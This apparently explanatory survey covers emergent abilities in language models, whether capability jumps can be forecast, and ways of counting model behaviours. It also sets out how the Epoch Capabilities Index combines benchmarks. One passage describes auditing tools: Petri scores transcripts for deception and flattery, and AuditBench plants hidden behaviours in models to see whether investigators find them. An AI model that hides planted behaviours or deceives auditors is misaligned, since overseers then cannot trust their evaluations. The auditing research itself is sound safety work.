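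Another experiment from 2025 found a sharp transition in the loss itself, so the scoring rule can't have caused it. According to the survey, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above that share, the models learned the facts. A similar transition appeared as model size increased. Gu and colleagues explain that a model has limited capacity and training uses it where it reduces the loss most, so the model doesn't store rare facts until it has spare capacity.

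### The luck of a training run

Most charts of ability against size show one model at each size. Training involves chance, though, because the model starts from random parameters and sees its data in a random order. Researchers control both with a number called a seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each size, identical except for the seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that failed, with few in between.

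As model size increased, the share of training runs that succeeded grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A chart with one run per size could therefore show a jump or a steady rise, depending on the random seeds. The runs still fell into two groups, successes and failures, when Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error. No model with fewer than three layers succeeded in any run, so the results didn't depend on chance alone.

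The researchers couldn't afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset the final layers to random values and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. The copies with 0.5 billion parameters again split into two groups, while those with 1.5 billion all scored around the guessing rate or above. This split mostly reflected whether a copy answered in a valid multiple-choice format, which is a modest ability.

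Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that chance played a similar role in models trained from scratch on ordinary text. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and tested whether each model could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In a typical run, the probability of the right number stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. Every run at the two largest sizes succeeded, but some runs at smaller sizes never did.

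Baherwani and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier tokens it uses for a prediction. When they copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from a version of the model saved just after a leap into the version saved just before it, the earlier version recovered most of the missing performance. This is the best evidence here that something abrupt happens in the model itself, though only for very simple tasks in small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that an even smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters and trained on Shakespeare, switched suddenly from producing fragments to producing recognisable words, with no visible change in its loss curve.

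Large surveys of models show much smoother changes with size. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) studied two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. This is compatible with sudden jumps, because a benchmark combines many questions and a collection combines models with different seeds, data and methods, so jumps at different points average out into a smooth curve.

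### Can smaller models predict the jump?

Schaeffer and colleagues defined emergent abilities by two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei, who compiled the list of 137 abilities, put unpredictability first when he explained why emergence matters. A better score may remove the sharpness without helping anyone predict the score they care about. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when.

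A model's average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than its performance on individual tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposed and validated a formula that links a model's loss to this average, but left the prediction of individual tasks to future work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that performance, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, which needn't fall steadily as the model improves.

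Berti and colleagues review several ways researchers have tried to get around this. One is to sample a small model's answers repeatedly until it succeeds, which can reveal success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. Hu and colleagues (2023) used this to predict the performance of larger models, though only up to 2.4 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues (2024) instead trained small models directly on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and used the results to estimate the scale at which it would appear without such training. Their method works up to about four times the scale of the models they tested. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, but that some abilities remained unpredictable.

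Work from 2026 has improved small-scale experiments, but extrapolating from them to much larger models still compounds small errors. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, if researchers try enough training settings. They could fit the law accurately with 256 combinations of settings per model size, but couldn't fit it reliably with 16.

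Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the formation of an attention head that looks at the previous token to predict when each of 30 small models would learn to continue repeated sequences. The runs formed the head in almost the same order as they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the warning typically came about 15% of the training period in advance. When Howe blocked the ability in ten runs where the head was useful for other reasons, this signal gave a false alarm every time, and only a combined signal avoided the error. The method needs a known precursor, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

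### What this does to a count of abilities

Suppose that four successive models get 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% of tokens right on the 20-token answers in the table. With exact match and a pass mark of 10%, the ability appears in the second model. With a pass mark of 50%, it appears in the fourth. If the examiner scores single tokens and sets the pass mark at 75%, the first model already has it. All three choices are reasonable, so a count of new abilities per model depends on which one the examiner makes. It also depends on chance, because a developer usually trains a large model only once, and another seed might have produced the ability one model earlier or later.

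The scoring rule can change whether progress seems to speed up. Accuracy per token rises by 10, 5 and then 4 percentage points over these four models, while exact match rises by 11, 24 and then 46. In a collection of a hundred such tasks, all hundred could pass the 50% mark with the fourth model. The number of new abilities would then jump, although accuracy per token had risen by only four points. If the answers were five tokens long, the same jump would come two models earlier.

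## Can the range of a model's behaviour be counted directly?

A fixed list of tasks misses abilities that nobody thought to test. The alternative is to examine the model itself and count the kinds of behaviour it shows. This requires deciding how similar two outputs must be to count as one kind, and when to stop looking.

### Using one model to search another

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one language model, the "scientist", to search for tasks that test another, the "subject". In each round, the scientist receives a random sample of the tasks found so far and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a short program with instructions and a scoring rule. It tries the tasks on the subject and adjusts their difficulty. It then compares the new family with the most similar earlier tasks and keeps it only if it is "interestingly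 new". The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times, and the method records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but couldn't carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less often on the hardest tasks.

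| Scientist | Subject | New tasks in 5,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1,395 |

Changing the scientist model more than doubled the number of tasks counted for the same subject, while switching to a much weaker subject left it almost unchanged. The count includes tasks that the subject failed, so it mostly measures how many different tasks the scientist can invent. Counting only successes wouldn't fix this, because the scientist adapts the difficulty to the subject, so a weak model gets easier tasks. When Lu and colleagues gave the small Llama model the 1,330 tasks written for GPT-4o, it did worse in nearly every group. Using the same tasks for both models is fairer, but it turns the collection into an ordinary benchmark. The search was far from finished, since about a fifth of the scientist's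 proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds.

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) limits the search to one field at a time. A model divides the field into capabilities, and the system tests some of them and estimates performance on the rest. The results show strengths and weaknesses across the field, but the number of capabilities depends on which model divided it.

Later tools mostly look for behaviour that matters for safety. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from scenarios that researchers describe in plain language. An "auditor" model acts out each scenario with the model under test, playing the users and simulating the software tools, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for deception, flattery and similar traits. Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often and how severely a model shows a single behaviour chosen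 by a researcher. Neither tool counts how many different behaviours a model has, and Anthropic acknowledged that Petri's original 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, so scores from before and after that change come from different tests and don't form a single series across generations.

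Nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours, so it is hard to know how much any such search misses. *AuditBench* (2026) gets around this by planting hidden behaviours in 56 models and testing whether an automated investigator can find them. The investigator's success depended heavily on its tools and on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that did well on their own failed to help the investigator. Failing to find a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

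### Estimating what the search missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from the animals in their traps. If many species appear in the traps only once, there are probably many more that the traps missed. The Chao1 estimator turns this into a formula:

S = S_obs + f₁² / (2 · f₂)

Here S_obs is the number of species observed, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose a researcher samples a model's outputs and finds 300 kinds of behaviour, 80 of them seen once and 20 seen twice. The estimate is 300 + 80²/(2 · 20), or 460, so the sample missed at least 160 kinds and covers at most 65% of the total.

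The estimate is a minimum, as Hajič and Moss (2025) stress in *Knowing when to stop*, which applies Chao1 to a database of medieval chant. The database held 25,805 different chants for the Divine Office, the daily cycle of prayer, and the formula estimated that at least 20,661 more were missing. Hajič and Moss also found that about 5% of the chants added to the database from 1993 to 2020 were new to it, and that this share didn't fall. While new chants keep turning up at a steady rate, the true total could be far above the minimum.

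Chao1 is also sensitive to how the researcher sorts the observations. If a second researcher decides that 40 of the 80 behaviours seen once in the same sample are variants of common ones, the number observed drops to 260 and f₁ drops to 40. The estimate becomes 260 + 40²/(2 · 20), or 300, so merging 40 kinds lowers it by 160. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which also applies these estimators to music, calls finding a convincing equivalent of a species a crucial step. Researchers can use catalogue numbers to decide which chants are the same, but they have no such system for behaviours.

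The formula also assumes that the observations are roughly random draws. The tasks from automated capability discovery aren't, because the scientist tries to avoid repeats and the filter removes those that remain. How often a task recurs is then little help in estimating how many others exist. The formula is better suited to random testing. *STADS* (2018) proposed the same family of estimators for fuzzing, which tests ordinary software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs.

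Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the idea to what language models know. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and merged names that led to the same page. They counted how often each theorem came up and estimated how many more would appear in a sample 100 times larger. They did this once for items with "theorem" in the name and once for a wider class that included lemmas, laws and formulas.

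| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Wider class named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,266 | 1,703 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,289 | 2,645 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 753 | 1,194 | 1,313 | 2,481 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 147 | 293 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 162 | 203 |

According to these estimates, a small Mistral model knows about six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is hard to believe. More likely, Claude kept naming the same famous theorems. The method measures what a model produces in reply to one prompt, and Li and colleagues found that the totals rose with clearer instructions, with requests for 20 theorems instead of 10, and with a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random.

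Some of the totals are also impossible. The wider class includes every theorem in the narrower one, yet DeepSeek-V3's estimate falls from 241 to 203. In a similar test on diseases, the Mistral model supposedly knew 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. The estimator itself helps to explain this. If *n*ₛ is the number of items seen exactly *s* times, the predicted number of new items in a further sample *t* times as large is

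h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + hₖnₖ, with hₛ = −(−t)ˢ · P(Bin(k, 1/(t+1)) ≥ s)

The last factor is the probability of at least *s* successes in *k* tries, each with a chance of 1/(t+1), and it limits the effect of the large powers of *t*. With *t* = 100 and *k* = 8, the setting that worked best for most models, each theorem seen once adds about 8 to the prediction, each seen twice subtracts 26, each seen three times adds 52, and each seen four times subtracts 65. If one theorem appeared three times instead of four, the prediction would rise by nearly 120.

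Li and colleagues checked their predictions against data they had held back, and the predictions were accurate. But the held-back data was at most three times as large as the data they predicted from, whereas the published totals are extrapolations to 100 times as much data.

More kinds of output don't always mean more ability, either. A model that gives nine different dates for the same battle has more kinds of answer than one that always gives the right date. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) measures a model's uncertainty by using related estimators to count the distinct meanings in its answers.

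### Variety in a model's answers

Diversity scores measure how much a model's answers differ when it is given the same open-ended request many times, without estimating a total. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models 1,100 requests, such as "Tell me a riddle", and drew ten answers to each. They counted two answers as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A small language model trained on the researchers' own judgements sorted the answers and matched human labels 79% of the time.

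| Model family | Size | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 6.74 |
| | 8 billion | 5.24 |
| | 70 billion | 2.49 |
| | 405 billion | 3.20 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 5.66 |
| | 9 billion | 3.25 |
| | 27 billion | 3.03 |

Larger models in a family usually gave fewer distinct answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Some of the small models' variety was of little use. The smallest Llama scored 2.81 out of 10 on a measure that combined variety with quality, while the largest scored 3.39. But the smallest Gemma had the highest combined score of all, at 4.63, so poor quality doesn't explain the whole pattern.

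Different models also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 real requests from more than 70 models. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. For 25 leading models, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

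These figures need a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request will be somewhat alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition remains unexplained. However, people also compare time to a river, and nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, so these figures don't show whether people's answers would vary more.

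The same paper shows how much a count depends on how the items are sorted. Jiang and colleagues had illustrated their finding with metaphors about time, which seemed to form two groups on a chart. Schaeffer and colleagues took 2,150 of these metaphors from the original project and sorted them by several standard methods. Two methods found four and five groups. A third found 42 or 44, depending on how much detail it kept from the embeddings. When a language model listed what each text compared time to, it found 144 different things, although 90% of the answers mentioned a river.

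*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids this problem by asking for one-word answers. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree request, and when the models were asked just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In the 20 categories that Parikh could compare with surveys of American students, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. The students had listed as many examples as they could, but this difference in procedure alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

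Models that make similar choices can still write in different styles. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) finds that individual models keep their own stylistic habits, such as sentence length and vocabulary.

Post-training seems to cause much of the narrowing. Parikh tested saved versions of open models from successive stages of training. Before post-training, 23% of answers from the largest model (32 billion parameters) matched the most common answer across all 105 models. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, 54% did. Later stages changed this share little. Part of the rise comes from the model learning to answer requests at all. Even so, post-training can make a model more useful while making its usual answers less varied.

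Diversity scores measure only what a model does by default, so a lower score needn't mean that the model can do fewer things. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would bring out more variety. When they told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings spread out in more directions, with one measure of this rising from 44 to 120. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. In an earlier round of Parikh's study, 44 models gave 4 different answers between them when asked for a fruit and 12 when asked for an unusual one, but 44% of the answers to the second question were durian.

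### What people use models for

Companies that run chatbots can also sort the requests they receive. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites research on ChatGPT, which had more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025. About 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work, and practical guidance and writing made up more than half of all messages. The paper also cites Anthropic's estimate that nearly 20% of Claude messages involved content creation, academic research or similar work. The two companies use different categories, so these figures can't show which model has the wider range of uses.

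A single set of requests can yield 6, 17 or more than 300 kinds of use, depending on which categories are counted. Jiang and colleagues took 26,070 open-ended requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sorted them into 6 broad categories, which they divided into 17 narrower ones. GPT-4o then labelled the full set and proposed another 314 categories for requests that didn't fit.

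Usage data record things that people actually want, but they reflect the users as much as the model. New kinds of request may appear because the service has become cheaper or reached more professions, or because people have discovered something the model could already do, as happened with "TL;DR" and GPT-2. A rare ability may never appear in the data.

### The complexity of the trained network

It is also possible to ignore behaviour and measure the network. The number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity, because many parameters can change without affecting what the network does. The local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures how tightly training has constrained them. Start from the trained parameters and consider all nearby settings whose loss is worse by less than a small amount ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of that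 region. As *Almost Bayesian* (2025) sets out, when ε is small,

V(ε) ≈ ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient and *m* is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. If *m* is 1, reducing ε tenfold divides the volume by 10 to the power λ.

For example, if a network has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and its loss is x² + y², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just x², *y* can take any value, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε and λ is ½. A higher λ means that more parameters need precise values.

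Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a real network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling parameter settings near the trained ones. They have to choose how large a neighbourhood to consider. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, call the coefficient a principled measure of complexity, but note that earlier work had left unclear whether the estimates were accurate for large networks. Outsiders can't estimate λ for most leading models, because the companies keep the parameters secret.

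Even a perfect estimate wouldn't be a count of behaviours. A network that had learned one general rule for combining skills might need far fewer precisely set parameters than a network that could only recite a million memorised random telephone numbers, and still do much more.

### Trends across model generations

To show whether range is growing faster, researchers need to apply one method to many generations of models. Two studies from 2026 did this for diversity. Patel and colleagues gave the same requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared answers from different companies' models. On a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers (one minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the requests collected by Jiang and colleagues, it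 fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The distance also fell in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, which varied the models used to represent each company.

This is good evidence that the models' answers have become more alike, at least as embeddings measure it. It doesn't show that any single model's range has shrunk, because two models could both learn a hundred new skills and still become more similar. Patel and colleagues also collected only one answer per model for each request, so they couldn't measure how varied each model's own answers were.

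Parikh finds a less consistent trend. The study scores each model by how unlikely its answers are among those of all the other models. Scores are in bits, and each extra bit means an answer is half as likely. Newer models from six major providers tended to give more common answers, but the trend was no longer clear when Parikh compared only models in the same size class. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional. Claude models did too, down to 1.00 bits for Opus 4.5, but several later ones became less conventional again, including Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98 bits. The growing use of reasoning may also affect the trend. Switching reasoning off in 25 models that allow it raised their average score from 1.54 to 2.10 bits.

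*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares news writing by two generations of models. The newer models used a narrower range of grammar and especially of vocabulary, while human news writing stayed about the same. But the older models had only been pre-trained, while the newer ones had also been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from that of post-training.

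None of these studies counts kinds of behaviour, and the studies that do attempt a count don't follow a long series of model generations. Li and colleagues come closest by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, but their two measures disagree. GPT-4o named fewer theorems, but its estimated total was higher. A proper series would need the same searcher, sorting rule and number of attempts for every model, and the old models would have to remain available. When Parikh expanded the census from 31 categories to 96, some models from the earlier round were no longer available.

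## How can many benchmarks be combined into one capability score?

Nobody has counted the behaviours of a long series of models, but researchers have benchmark scores for hundreds of them. But models quickly reach near-perfect scores on a benchmark, and a new one can be so hard that it can't distinguish between weaker models. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out what a pronoun refers to, so neither benchmark can measure all the progress from GPT-2 to o3.

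The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by putting many benchmarks, and the models tested on them, on a single scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it draws on 41 benchmarks and is a rescaled, regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' index.

### From exam questions to benchmarks

The method is based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard paper may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy paper, so you can't rank them by marks alone. Item response theory estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from which questions each student got right and wrong. Each question also has a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability.

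Ho and colleagues apply the same formula to whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues chose this S-shaped curve (a logistic function) because benchmark scores generally rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as models improve.

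To get from a score *p* back to capability, we can turn the formula round:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, a model that scores 27% is about one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is about two units above it, so the two models are three units apart. The next table adds a model three units below the weaker one and another three units above the stronger one.

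| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −4 | 2% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99% |

Each model is three units better than the one before, but the gains in score are 25, 61 and 11 percentage points. Near either end of the curve, a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimated capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model of Epoch AI's data. A language model that scores 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath should have an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, while one that scores 95% should have an ECI of 176, give or take 4. The uncertainty is larger at 95% because the curve is about five times flatter there than at 50%.

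How long a benchmark stays useful depends on its discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
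| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates similar models better than WeirdML does, but only over a short stretch of the scale. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the best models would pass through ARC-AGI's useful range in about 11 months and WeirdML's in two and a half years. When a benchmark separates similar models poorly, it is usually because it mixes easy and hard tasks, so models solve a few more at a time as they improve.

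### Linking old tests to new ones

Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models connect them. Suppose both benchmarks below have a discrimination of 1, and the older one has a difficulty of 0.

| | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27% | – | −1 |
| Model B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Model C | – | 73% | 5 |

Model B's score of 88% on the older benchmark gives it a capability of 2. Its 12% on the newer benchmark puts it two units below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 4. Model C is one unit above that difficulty, so its capability is 5, six units higher than Model A's.

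The whole comparison depends on Model B. If Model B had scored 20% on the newer benchmark instead of 12%, the estimate for Model C would fall from 5 to 4.4, even though Model C's result had not changed. Testing several models on both benchmarks makes the link more reliable, and is also necessary to estimate discrimination, which was assumed in the example.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were therefore missing, and the average model had about seven. They left out models with three or fewer scores. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI gives priority to testing frontier models and has patchier results for smaller ones, so the gaps aren't random. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions and collected the rest of the scores from other sources, which often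 used different prompts or software tools for different models.

To fit the formula, a computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1, then adjusts them all together to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual benchmark scores. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The calculation takes a few seconds. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any tendency for newer models to get higher capability scores comes from the benchmark results.

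Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so nearly all the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve, which makes it hard to locate the middle. The estimates are also much less certain than those for older benchmarks.

The index also differs from ordinary item response theory in using one average score per benchmark, because answers to individual questions are not available for many benchmarks. MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions therefore count as a single result. This makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. If a benchmark's makers split it into two halves of equal difficulty and published both scores, it would have about twice as much influence on the index without adding any information.

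### What a point means

The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the gaps between them stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every discrimination has no effect either. Researchers therefore have to choose two values to fix the scale. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.7 to 0.8 units apart on the older scale, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so one older unit equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points.

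The ECI's zero is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A model that scores 165 isn't 10% more capable than GPT-5, which scores 150. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but fitting the formula doesn't prove that it is.

A common scale lets researchers measure the gap between models tested on different benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the ECI to check how outdated the models in academic studies are. Across 12,668 papers, the typical study tested models about 10 points behind the best one available at the time, or half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But most papers didn't state when the tests took place. Among the 746 that did and whose models had ECI scores, the typical gap was only 3.5 points.

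### The 2026 change to a Bayesian model

Ho and colleagues' original error bars showed how far a model's estimated capability could move before the fit became 5% worse. This is a useful check, but it doesn't give the probability that the true value lies within the bars. Epoch AI's later scores had 90% confidence intervals. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents as a better-justified way to estimate uncertainty.

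The new version keeps the same formula. It starts from very wide ranges of possible model capabilities and benchmark difficulties, then draws thousands of complete sets of values, favouring those that fit the observed scores. A model's ECI is its average capability across these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores in that range are the most informative.

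Each benchmark also has its own noise level. The expected scatter around a predicted score μ is

standard deviation = 2 · σ_b · √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's scatter at a score of 50%. The scatter shrinks to about 44% of σ_b at a score of 95%, because there is less room for a score to vary near the top. This partly makes up for the flatter curve. A single score of 95% then leaves the capability about 2.3 times as uncertain as a score of 50% would, instead of five times as in the simpler model with constant noise.

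Under the new method, scores for models stronger than GPT-4 shifted by only about 1 point on average, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The main gain is that Epoch AI can now give the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

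These probabilities depend on the formula being right and the benchmarks being a fair selection. They also describe uncertainty relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores are fixed by definition. If GPT-5's true lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 10% larger than estimated, each point would stand for 10% more capability, and a model 24 points above GPT-5 would drop to about 22 points above it.

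Perfect scores cause a further problem because the formula never quite reaches 100%, so a model with full marks would need infinite capability. Epoch AI therefore treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's discrimination, a model would need to be 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty to get that score under the formula. With a limit of 99%, the figure would be 22 points. Other scores and the allowance for noise reduce the effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice still matters.

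### The latest scores

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, as Bogaart and colleagues report. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Later that month, the top two places belonged to Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The formula predicts that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 will score 99.3% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, a difference too small to be useful, but 87% and 91% on WeirdML. As steeper benchmarks saturate, the ranking of the best models depends on a shrinking set of tests that are either broad or very hard.

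Past scores can also change. Epoch AI fits all the models together, so new results can change the score of a model whose own data stayed the same. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave the model an ECI of 166, three points below its November score. The change of method came between the two scores, and new benchmark results may have contributed too. A trend line should therefore use scores from a single fit.

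### How much one number captures

A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing models' actual benchmark scores with those predicted from a single capability score for each model. The predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The predictions were fitted to these same benchmark scores, so they would probably be somewhat less accurate for new results.

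A few dimensions were enough in other analyses too. Ho and colleagues cite Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who found that a handful of components explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. They also describe an analysis by Epoch AI's Greg Burnham (2025), which used nearly the same data as their own and in which two components explained most of the variation. The first closely matched the capability index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because models with a high value were good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, a combination common among Claude models.

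Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, independently used item response theory to build a single capability score from the testing company Artificial Analysis's results for 785 model versions. They combined this with sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models. Their estimate of how strongly buyers respond to capability changed little when they used different sets of benchmarks, as expected if those benchmarks mostly reflect the same thing. But general capability seems to matter much more for some uses than for others. In programming, a leading model's share of use halved in about nine weeks as newer models arrived. In role-play it took seven months, and in translation the share didn't fall at all.

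A single score also works largely because models improve over time. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will rise together across several generations, even if the skills behind them have little in common. Similarly, children's vocabulary and shoe size are correlated because both increase with age. A single score can therefore easily separate GPT-4 from GPT-5 but still be a poor guide to how two models released in the same month compare. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

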